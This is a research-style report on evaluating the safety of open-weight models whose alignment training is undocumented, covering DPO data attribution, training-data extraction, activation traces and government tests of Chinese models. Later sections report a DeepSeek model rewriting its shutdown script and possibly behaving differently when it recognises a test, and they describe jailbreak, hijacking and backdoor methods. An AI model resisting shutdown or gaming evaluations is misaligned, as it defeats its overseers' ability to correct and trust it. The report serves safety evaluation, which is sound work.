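*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska et al., 2025) compares PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO by applying each to the same fine-tuned checkpoint of Meta's original LLaMA 7B base model. The training data mixed general instructions with safety examples. PPO and DPO produced the safest models. ORPO came last on safety, and its score dropped sharply on requests unlike those in its training data. The age of the base model is a bigger concern than the scoring, because the automated judge agreed with human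 annotators on 98.4% of safety judgements. On factual accuracy, KTO did best at low temperature and DPO at high temperature, so that ranking also depended on a setting unrelated to training.

### Changing only the data

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, kept the base model and training settings fixed and changed the SFT data. They compared the public mixture behind Tülu 3, an older collection called Orca, and SmolTalk, which Hugging Face researchers built for small chat models. Mathematics makes up 36% of the Tülu mixture and 23% of SmolTalk. In the Tülu mixture, 95% of conversations have a single turn, while 70% of SmolTalk's have several.

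On Llama 3.1 8B, these differences almost disappeared in the average over 14 benchmarks. The base model scored 41.7, and fine-tuning raised it to 50.3 with Tülu, 51.4 with SmolTalk and 47.7 with Orca. Djuhera and colleagues combined the best examples from Tülu and SmolTalk into a smaller mixture, which matched or beat both on key benchmarks. Different datasets can therefore lead to about the same scores. More specific tests separate them a little better. On the coding test HumanEval, for example, Tülu reached 58.5 and SmolTalk 54.5.

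The base model mattered more than the choice between these two datasets. Both raised Llama's HumanEval score by about 20 points or more, but raised SmolLM2 1.7B's only from 0.6 to 1.8. The study covers only SFT, and its benchmarks test skills and instruction-following, so it provides little evidence of how a dataset changes refusals.

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) compared models at different stages of training. They asked each of 77 open-weight models 35,000 questions about which of two things, such as a banjo or a car, is more like a third. They used the answers to map how each model relates 128 objects, then measured how well each map fitted one built from the judgements of about 12,000 people. Instruction tuning was the best predictor of a good fit, even after adjusting for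 size and other design choices. In the few OLMo, Instella and Llama models with a checkpoint for each stage, the fit improved after SFT and DPO and changed less after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

A human-like map of objects could therefore be a weak sign of SFT or DPO. However, Studdiford and colleagues describe their comparison of training stages as qualitative because so few models have the necessary checkpoints. Their study uses "alignment" to mean similarity to human concepts, so a model could score well on it and still help with fraud.

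### Tracing a safety problem to preference data

Open data lets researchers trace a behaviour back to the training examples that produced it. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, did this with Dolci and reported the work in *Predictive Data Debugging* in June 2026. The Allen Institute (Ai2, 2026) described the work in September.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes how to predict the effects of DPO before any preference training takes place. The researchers pass the preferred and rejected answers through a model and use a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into separate features, to find the concepts that distinguish the two. They predict that DPO will strengthen or weaken those concepts. Each concept can be traced to a cluster of examples, which researchers can remove or offset before training again. Goodfire reports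 that the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what models learned (R² = 0.9).

DPO on Dolci improved general performance but made models more likely to help with harmful requests presented as fiction or hypotheticals. Before DPO, the model refused a request to describe an illegally modified handgun for a thriller, but it complied afterwards. Goodfire found pairs in the data where the preferred answer accepted such a framing and the rejected answer was a refusal. When trained on a corrected dataset, the model refused again, and its performance improved by a similar amount. This helps explain why Latif and colleagues saw unsafe answers increase after DPO on Olmo 3 7B.

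Retraining makes the method much stronger than a search for suspicious examples. Bhalla and colleagues also tested it on traits they had planted. To make the model bring up goblins, for instance, they rewrote the answers to 5% of the SFT prompts and generated new pairs of answers for 5% of the DPO prompts. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions. The corrections greatly reduced most planted traits, though deleting individual tokens worked less well for broad ones such as overconfidence.

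After DPO, models gave more web links on sensitive subjects, and nearly all of the links Goodfire checked were invented. The models also began to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics, although their average sycophancy score barely changed. Goodfire could only partly reverse these changes. It also uses its account to promote a product built on the method, so independent tests would be useful.

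Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examined OLMo 2 7B, whose rate of harmful answers rose sharply between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, but only when the prompt also contained distracting material. Goodfire matched the change in the model's activations to individual training examples, then edited the data and retrained to confirm the link. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested methods of this kind by removing the examples each method identified as the cause of a behaviour, retraining from Olmo's mid-training checkpoint, and comparing the result with removing the same number of examples at random. It found that filtering worked much less well than expected.

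### When a finding carries over

Findings about a post-training method are hard to apply to other models. DPO produced one of Janiak and colleagues' safest models, but DPO on Dolci made models less safe. Readers therefore can't tell from a model card that names DPO whether it made the model more or less safe.

Findings about a dataset transfer better to other models. Ai2's account concerns Olmo, but Goodfire ran most of its case studies on other base models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to a 70-billion-parameter Llama that it trained on Tülu 3's preference data. If the developer of an undocumented model is known to have used either dataset, evaluators have good reason to test the model with fictional framings. The model may still behave unexpectedly if the developer filtered the data, mixed it with much more of its own, or added a later round of safety training.

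Reasoning backwards, from a behaviour to the data, is much weaker. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer used preference pairs like Dolci's. Suppose also that 90% of models trained on such pairs fall for fictional framings, as do 50% of models trained on other data. If the model falls for them, the chance that its developer used such pairs becomes

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.18 / 0.58 ≈ 31%

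These percentages are invented, but in general a common behaviour can't show which of its many possible causes produced it. An unusual behaviour can be better evidence. Dolci contains a cluster of fan fiction about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, and after DPO, models wrote such scenes enthusiastically. If a model wrote enthusiastically about this subject but declined similar ones, that would be stronger evidence of how it was post-trained than a general tendency to write fiction.

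When an undocumented model's base model is public, an evaluator can apply a public post-training recipe to it and compare the result with the developer's assistant. Tülu 3 makes this comparison possible for Llama 3.1. The comparison shows what a known recipe does to that base model, but not what the developer did differently.

### Comparing activations before and after training

A base model and its assistant respond to the same text with slightly different activations, and the difference can contain clues about the training in between. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions of a model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, they calculated

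δⱼ = average over the samples of (h_after,ⱼ − h_before,ⱼ)

where h is the model's activation at its middle layer. They then read the result in two ways. One translates δ into the words most closely associated with it. The other, called steering, adds a multiple of δ to the activations while the model writes, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning taught.

One test used a Qwen2.5 7B model that other researchers had made prefer cats by training it on sequences of numbers. The associated words included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". When steered, the model mentioned cats in a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

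Minder and colleagues gave activation results like these to an AI agent and asked it to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. They tested 33 specially trained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. After sending five prompts to both the original and fine-tuned versions, the agent identified the general purpose in 91% of cases. An agent that could send 50 prompts but didn't see the activation results did so in 39%. The first agent identified the purpose in detail in 30% of cases, and the second in 1%.

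Nearly all of these models had learned one narrow subject, and ordinary post-training is much more varied. When Minder and colleagues applied the method to broad chat training, they found little or no trace. They think the clear traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a constant bias toward baking can improve the model's predictions. Adding one sample of general text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the subject.

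*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested a more realistic setup with OLMo 2 1B. It mixed quirks, such as mentioning Italian food, into 1.2% to 2.4% of the normal preference data instead of adding a narrow round of training at the end. How easily the researchers could read the quirks from the model's activations depended strongly on the training method, how they had generated the data, and which checkpoint they used for comparison.

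A clear trace in an undocumented assistant is good evidence that some late stage of training concentrated on one subject. The trace can be visible even if the only model available for comparison is the original base model, as Minder and colleagues found with five planted false beliefs in two model families. The absence of a trace provides almost no evidence about the training, because a refusal stage mixed with mathematics, coding and chat could easily leave nothing for this method to find. The comparison is impossible for models such as Qwen3 32B, whose base model Alibaba has not released.

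### Drawing out post-training examples

Language models memorise some of their training data, and the chat template can be used to extract some of what they memorised in post-training. Normally the software inserts the user's message after a marker that opens the user's turn, and the model writes the reply. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave models only this marker. The model invents a user's message and usually an answer too. Because developers typically introduce the template in post-training, the invented conversations tend to resemble post-training examples. The technique requires control over the exact text that reaches the model, which anyone running open weights has.

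Barbero and colleagues generated a million texts with OLMo 2 13B and looked for the closest match to each among the 939,000 examples in the model's SFT data. They compared meanings with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and counted a text as memorised if the similarity was 0.95 or more. Comparing characters would have missed at least nine out of ten of these matches. In one case, the model reproduced an arithmetic problem almost exactly but changed some of the multiple-choice options. The embedding similarity was 0.986, but the character similarity was 0.699, below the usual threshold of 0.9.

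The template made a modest difference. The average similarity to the nearest real example was 0.892 when the model received the full opening and 0.857 when it received only the marker for the start of a text.

To see how useful the texts were, Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 of them after some filtering. They compared the result with a model they had trained on the original data.

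| Benchmark | Original SFT data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 50.3 |

Researchers also recovered problems used in reinforcement learning, some word for word. This surprised them because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and doesn't directly train a model to reproduce the questions.

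Barbero and colleagues could confirm their matches only because the training data was public. When they gave Qwen2.5 7B Instruct the same kind of prompt, it produced a plausible request for help with Python code and a worked problem on nested square roots. These look like post-training examples, but outsiders have no dataset to check them against. Some could come from earlier training, since developers often include instructions in mid-training. Sampling the base model with the same opening would give some idea of how many of them do.

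The extracts don't show proportions either, because models memorised some examples far better than others, particularly those similar to earlier training data. If 1% of extracted conversations contain a refusal, the true share in the training data could be much higher or lower. The extracts also don't include the order of the training stages, the rubrics or the reward model. They may not come from the developer's own data, because a student model can learn examples that its teacher had memorised.

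*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) presents another method for when both the base and finished models are public, as with DeepSeek-R1. It combines gradients from the base model, which show how an example would change the weights, with labels from the finished model to find data that approximates the original training data. Data that would move the weights in a similar direction can help someone build a similar model, but it doesn't prove what the developer used.

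### Why different recipes fit the same model

Even perfect measurements of a model's behaviour would leave several recipes possible. A standard result, which Bhalla and colleagues use as their starting point, describes the best solution to preference training:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

π₀(y | x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and π* is the trained model's. The reward r says how good the answer is, and β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the starting model. If all refusals of a request earn one reward and all other answers earn another, training multiplies the odds of refusal by exp(gap/β), where "gap" is the difference between the two rewards.

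If a starting model refuses 20% of the time, a reward gap of 0.2 with β = 0.1 multiplies its odds of refusing by e², or about 7.4, so the trained model refuses 65% of the time. A gap of 1 with β = 0.5 has the same effect. A model that already refused 65% of the time and had no preference training would also show the same refusal rate.

Access to the starting model rules out the last possibility and shows what training favoured overall. But it doesn't separate the reward from β, or show whether training rewarded a refusal for being safe, polite or short. Real post-training also combines several stages and may stop well before reaching the best solution, so even more training histories could have produced the same model.

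A model's own account of its post-training is weak evidence. A model that says it comes from a certain company, or that its developer used RLHF, is producing a likely answer, which it may have learned from its developer's identity examples, a teacher model's outputs, or chatbot transcripts on the web. A default system prompt can also change the answer. A claim to be another company's assistant is a reason to look for distillation, but it has other explanations, and a developer can remove it with a small amount of training. A model's description of its own refusal training is even weaker evidence, because ordinary training doesn't require that description to be accurate.

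### How pretraining shapes alignment

Differences that seem to come from post-training can originate in the base model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the data was added synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved either well or badly.

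They then gave the base models questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but tempting, such as deceiving an evaluator or avoiding a shutdown. They drew the first set of questions from articles and the second from textbooks, and the synthetic documents covered situations from only the first set. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Article questions | Textbook questions |
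|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% is large, and the textbook results show that the model hadn't just memorised answers to particular situations. The 45% is harder to interpret, because a model choosing at random would score 50%.

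Tice and colleagues next put all four models through the same SFT and DPO, closely following the Olmo 3 recipe. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the model with unaltered pretraining data. An outsider comparing the two finished assistants could easily credit this 25-point gap to better alignment training, although their post-training was identical.

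After post-training, the model pretrained on text about misaligned AI was less misaligned than the one pretrained on unaltered data, though it had been more misaligned before. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. If so, a finished model's behaviour is a poor guide even to whether pretraining made it more or less misaligned.

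The gap might have been smaller with a fuller post-training recipe. The safety examples in the SFT and DPO data mostly covered misuse, such as dangerous requests, rather than deception or power-seeking by the model itself, and the recipe left out reinforcement learning. The experiment also used one training run per condition and asked models to choose between written options instead of letting them act.

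Developers could get most of the benefit without restarting pretraining. Tice and colleagues took a model that had finished mid-training and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them from the documents about aligned AI. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen such documents throughout. A developer could add a step like this and release the result as its base model, which would then already include part of the alignment training.

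## Judging the safety of a model whose alignment training is unknown

Evaluators may have to decide whether a model is safe enough to use without knowing how its developer trained it to behave. Some assume the model is unaligned until someone shows otherwise. Some judge it only by its behaviour in tests, and others give it credit for the record of its brand or base model. There are good arguments for all three approaches, but each sometimes gives the wrong answer.

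### Assuming the model is unaligned

The main argument for this assumption is that adopting an unsafe model can do more harm than rejecting a safe one. A company that rejects a safe model loses some savings, while one that adopts an unsafe model may discover the problem only after its products depend on it. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares them to Huawei and ZTE network equipment. American carriers kept buying that equipment because it was affordable and worked, and removing it then took years and a great deal of public money. The committee adds that Chinese models can differ from others "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", so a good test result may not be enough to show that a model is safe.

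How much evidence to demand depends on the use. If p is the probability that the model causes a serious failure, H is the cost of that failure, and B is the benefit over the next best option, using the model is worthwhile when

p × H < B

If using a model would bring a benefit of $50,000 but could cause a loss of $5 million, the probability of that loss must be below 1% for the expected benefit to exceed the expected loss. If the worst outcome is a bad summary of a public document, a much higher probability of failure is acceptable. A single default limit would be too strict for some uses and too lenient for others.

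Assuming that all undocumented models are unaligned also leads to poor predictions. In July 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai had reported no benchmark results on safeguards or on agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in an email or document take over an agent. Yet GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, and none of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it. It was probably harder to hijack than the other open-weight models in the comparison. Someone who made that assumption would have had no reason to prefer GLM-5.2 to the others.

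Requiring evidence before a risky use is still sensible. The mistake is to treat the lack of evidence as a finding about the model.

### Judging by behaviour alone

An article in Just Security argues that the US government should work with developers on testing standards and consider a model safe if it passes, whether it is open or closed, American or foreign. The measurable properties the article lists are susceptibility to jailbreaks and hijacking, the presence of backdoors, and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. This approach doesn't require trusting what developers say about themselves, and it gives them a reason to improve their models' behaviour instead of their documentation.

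But a test covers only the kinds of input it includes. If a model gives no harmful answers to n independent prompts, the highest harmful rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model gives no harmful answers to 3,000 test prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 per million requests. This limit holds only if real requests resemble the test prompts. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, so a test that never includes that input can't detect it, however many prompts it uses.

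Behavioural testing can mislead even without a hidden trigger, as it could have with Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025. CAISI asked the model politically sensitive questions and measured the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that its answers agreed with. The share was 7% in English, about 26% in Chinese, and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. An evaluator who tested only in English would have called the model relatively uncensored. The evaluator should have tested in Chinese too, but the reason to do so comes from knowing about the developer and the rules it works under, not from the model's English answers.

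### Relying on the record of relatives

Related models can provide useful evidence about a model because developers reuse data and later training often leaves earlier behaviour in place. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese base models consistently struggled to remove "information guidance", the Chinese Communist Party's policy of shaping public opinion through content. Checking the base model's record first would have helped anyone considering one of those derivatives.

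The record can also be out of date. In *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the safety organisation Concordia AI compared the model with its predecessor, V4 Pro 0424, and found that safety had "improved substantially", including a much stronger tendency to avoid persuasion on harmful topics. A buyer who relied on the older version's results would have underestimated the newer version's safety. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) also described stronger safety controls than in earlier versions, although the model could still disable software meant to shut it down.

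Judging a derivative by its base model's safety record is more dangerous when that record is good. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which even harmless fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been fairly safe before. It is therefore worth testing a derivative for its base model's known flaws and also repeating the tests on which the base model scored well.

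### What documentation adds

Documentation can show which behaviours the developer trained for, and therefore why a model refuses a request. Suppose two models decline to answer advanced questions about dangerous pathogens. One developer removed the subject from the pretraining data, while the other left it in and trained the model to refuse. The models could get identical scores but would pose different risks after modification. Casper and colleagues report that users can undo current refusal and unlearning methods within dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning, whereas the effects of filtering out a whole scientific domain seem to last longer. However, a model that lacks the knowledge can still answer if someone supplies a textbook or paper in the prompt.

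Knowing how a model was aligned can help explain an unexpected result. GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber questions but never refused to develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws) in ten agent tasks. This may be a gap in training, if Z.ai's safety examples were mainly questions and included few agent tasks. It may also be a policy choice, if Z.ai decided to permit exploit development because security researchers do it legitimately. Z.ai's refusal rules and training data could show which explanation is right, but more testing of the finished model probably couldn't.

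A third use is to check whether the training data contained prompts like those in the test. If a share c of the test prompts resembles the training data, the measured refusal rate is

c × a + (1 − c) × b

where a is the refusal rate on familiar prompts and b is the rate on new ones. With half the prompts familiar, a at 98% and b at 60%, the test gives 79%, although the model refuses only 60% of new requests. Private test sets reduce this problem, but they don't remove it, because a developer can train on similar prompts without ever seeing the test.

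Documentation can show which inputs the safety training never covered. If all the safety examples were single questions in English and Chinese, an evaluator with limited time should start with long conversations, agent tasks and other languages. Without documentation, the evaluator has to guess which inputs were left out.

Company policies are also evidence about process. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a risk management policy that requires separate approvals for offering a model as a hosted service and for releasing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones. The policy describes how the company intends to make release decisions, but not how it trained the models people already use.

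### When documents mislead

Anyone with the weights can check a model's behaviour, which matters because its documentation can be wrong or selective. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language model families from 2025 and found at least a brief mention of safety-related data curation for six. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with tests of what happens when someone tampers with the model, and they found no mention of training to resist tampering for any of the ten. They caution that developers may have taken measures they didn't mention, and that the survey doesn't assess whether the reported measures work.

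Even a specific statement from a developer about training can give the wrong impression. In October 2026 Moonshot said it had removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and reinforcement learning environments for Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) described the model as having reduced offensive abilities. Two months later the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested it on simulated corporate networks. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched Anthropic's restricted model from June on three new networks, the first open-weight model to do so. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that the institute didn't need to jailbreak or modify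 it. Each successful attack cost about $42.

Moonshot's statement could still be true despite these results. The company may have removed the data and still produced a model that is good at hacking, because general coding and agent skills are useful for attacking networks. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as closely intertwined as offensive hacking and defensive security. Moonshot also said only that it aimed not to extend the "absolute frontier" of cyber capability, and Mythos 5 isn't Anthropic's most capable model. But anyone who took the data removal as proof that K3.1 Pro was weak at hacking would have been badly mistaken.

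A model's behaviour can also mislead people about its causes. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, describes research in which politically sensitive terms in a prompt made DeepSeek write less secure code. It attributes this to DeepSeek's "inherent biases" instead of poor training data, because the vulnerabilities appeared only after the model had finished its reasoning. The timing shows where in the response the faults arose, but it doesn't rule out the training data, since a model can learn from its examples to write insecure code in final answers. Any bias must also have come from some stage of training.

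Casper and colleagues discuss "proof of training", cryptographic records that would in principle let outsiders verify how a developer trained a model, for instance that it excluded certain data. The method currently takes far too much computation to use on large models, and nuanced safety training is hard to express in a form that a program can verify. Until that changes, it makes sense to use documents to decide what to test and how to interpret the results. If a sound test contradicts a document about what a model does, the test should count for more.

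### A testing procedure

Evaluators should run new tests on the exact checkpoint that people will use, even if an earlier version has a long track record, and note the details listed in the identity record described earlier. Before measuring safety, they should reproduce one or two of the developer's published scores. CAISI did this for GLM-5.2 on a science test and a mathematics test, to rule out errors in its own set-up and check that the compressed weights performed normally. Small details can matter: CAISI's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without the answer format that Z.ai recommends. If users will have a filter in front of the model, evaluators should test with and without it.

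The next step is to vary the wording and context of the tests. They should include open requests for harmful help, requests with the same aim but no stated bad intention, and tasks in which the harmful step comes up partway through. Given the earlier results on evaluation framing, some versions should mention a test and others should not. The tests should also include jailbreaks. In Concordia AI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, attacks that adapted to the model's answers lowered safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.

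If an evaluator tries 31 attacks and reports the highest success rate, that rate can overstate how well the attack works, because some of it will be luck. CAISI avoided this in its hijacking test by using one set of scenarios to choose the best public attack and another to measure its success. It also checked how much relevant detail the answers to jailbroken requests contained, because a model may comply and still produce little of use. The best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers to cyber requests less detailed.

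The evaluator should then add languages and subjects that the developer may have treated specially, which can extend well beyond the obvious ones. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* found that questions about human rights, opposition or ethnic minorities in other countries could lead models to recite China's official positions. Kimi did so in about one in three answers on sensitive topics and DeepSeek in about one in four. Asking the same questions about several countries, in several languages, lets the evaluator separate the effect of the topic from those of the country and the language. For code, the evaluator can give the same task with a sensitive name, a neutral name and no name. The neutral version is useful because any extra detail might lower quality, and FDD notes that Western models could also get slightly worse when prompts contained the sensitive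 terms.

Judges from different lineages should score the answers, and people should read a sample that includes some cases where the judges agree, because judges often make the same mistakes.

An evaluator should then fine-tune the model on ordinary data and repeat the safety tests. Companies adapt open-weight models to customer service, medicine or their own code, so customers often use a different version from the one the developer released. In a hypothetical case, model A complies with 4% of harmful requests and model B with 6%, but after the same customer service training the figures are 21% and 8%. A company planning to fine-tune should then choose B, although A did better in the first test. Only a retest can show whether a real pair of models behaves this way. Each model should get the same data and a comparable amount of training, with several random seeds.

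The same tests are worth repeating on every derivative that someone intends to deploy, including merged models and compressed copies. The parent model's results can help evaluators decide which tests to run first, but they can't replace testing the derivative.

### What remains hard to test

Tampering is the largest gap in safety testing. Anyone who downloads a model can modify it to remove its safeguards, and thousands of models modified this way are already available. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning, pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging, quantization, distillation and direct changes to a model's activations among the methods that can make a model less safe. An evaluator can't try them all, and no existing test suite covers the full range. Fine-tuning attacks alone can vary in data, learning rate and length of training, and a defence that withstands one version may fail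 against another.

A result also depends on who runs the attack. Developers of defences often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best resist only several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a model that meets a demanding technical standard may not slow a determined person much. For this reason, CAISI describes its safeguard tests as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2.

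Safety results are also harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. Concordia AI often saw signs of this in DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 on the benchmarks for shutdown resistance and agentic misalignment. In the shutdown tests, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Both figures need caution because a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the shutdown as part of a puzzle and resist more often than it would in real work.

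Users upload new models to sharing sites every day, and testing each one after several kinds of tampering would take an enormous amount of computing power. Lineage tests could help, but using current methods to map a whole site would require millions of pairwise comparisons. Evaluators can begin with the most downloaded derivatives and those meant for high-risk uses, though this will miss harmful models that spread privately.

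### How government evaluators tested Chinese models

CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese open-weight models, one of them jointly with UK AISI. They differ considerably in what they cover.

| Published | Model | Main reference models | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Capability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, political narratives |
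| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, DeepSeek models | Capability, censorship in four languages |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Capability, cost |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Several Opus models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 | Capability, hijacking, cyber and biology safeguards |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models for cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | Hacking ability |

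NIST's 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* used 19 benchmarks and found the largest gaps. R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks as agents built on US frontier models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so CAISI didn't get these gaps by picking the weakest one. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models.

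These results are strong, but they cover three models from one developer and are weak evidence about Chinese models in general. GLM-5.2, a later model from another company, differs greatly from this pattern in its resistance to public hijacking attacks.

CAISI (2026) committed in advance to its overall set of benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the cost comparison, it excluded US models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Choosing benchmarks independently changed the result. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as US models released two months earlier, but in CAISI's tests it matched GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. The evaluation didn't test safeguards, so it can't support a claim that V4 Pro is safe or unsafe.

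For the safeguard tests in the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI ran the US models with the companies' filters on, as the public gets them. It ran the downloaded Chinese models without added filters, as someone hosting them would. This comparison is reasonable for a company choosing between an American service and a model on its own servers, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from alignment training. Filters can have a large effect. In Concordia AI's tests, guardrails improved DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813's resistance to attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points. Running an American open-weight model without filters would make the comparison more informative. CAISI switched the US companies' filters off for the capability tests, so "Opus 4.8" refers to a different set-up there than in the safeguard tests.

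Some of the samples are also small. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit development tasks, but by the formula given earlier, a true refusal rate of up to 26% would be consistent with that result if the tasks were independent. The result shows that the safeguards allow such help, but not that the model never refuses it.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out before Moonshot's planned release of the weights, and the hosting arrangements limited which tests the two institutes could run. It found that K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, on a simulated network with no active defenders. Its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting any of this work. The same assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score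 of 24% on an exploit benchmark where CAISI's earlier report gave 21.4%, so it is better to compare models within one report where possible.

None of these evaluations attributes a safety gap to a particular training method or stage, though others have been less careful. The guess that distillation explains K3's weak hacking results also appears in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, but not in the official assessment. When NIST published the DeepSeek results, the US commerce secretary said they showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". That is a policy judgement, and a comparison of one Chinese developer with two American ones can't establish that a model's country of origin makes it unsafe.

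### A reporting form

This form covers GLM-5.2 as CAISI tested it in July 2026. It draws on CAISI's report and, for the teacher entry, on the US agencies' distillation allegations, so Z.ai's own documents could fill some of the gaps. FP8 means each parameter uses eight bits.

| Item | Known or measured | Unknown | Claim it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GLM-5.2, released 16 June 2026; FP8 weights from Hugging Face | Commit and file hashes | The results apply to the FP8 version available at the time. |
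| Set-up | CAISI's servers, developer's recommended settings, maximum thinking, no added filter | Behaviour on Z.ai's own service | The results describe a self-hosted model. |
| Teacher | US agencies accuse Z.ai of distilling American models | Whether GLM-5.2 used any such data | No claim about inherited behaviour. |
| Alignment training | Z.ai reported no safeguard or agent security scores | Stages, data, rules on refusals | Alignment training is unknown, not absent. |
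| Malicious cyber questions | Refused most of 30, with and without the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Results with a second, unrelated judge | It usually refuses openly malicious questions of this kind. |
| Exploit development | Refused 0 of 10 agent tasks | Whether Z.ai meant to allow this | Its safeguards permit such help when nobody states a malicious aim. |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more often than US models and less often than other Chinese models tested | Accuracy of the answers; share of the gap due to US companies' filters | Self-hosted, it is more willing to answer than the US services tested. |
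| Agent hijacking | No success for public attacks; adaptive attacks took longer than on other open models, but less long than on US models | Resistance to new kinds of attack | It is probably harder to hijack than the other open models tested. |
| Languages and political topics | No results | Any difference between languages or subjects | No claim. |
| Recognising tests | No results | Whether it behaves differently when it detects a test | No claim that test behaviour matches ordinary use. |
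| After fine-tuning | No results | Effects of ordinary training and of deliberate tampering | No claim about any modified version. |
| Cause | No controlled comparison | Which part of training produced any result | No causal claim. |
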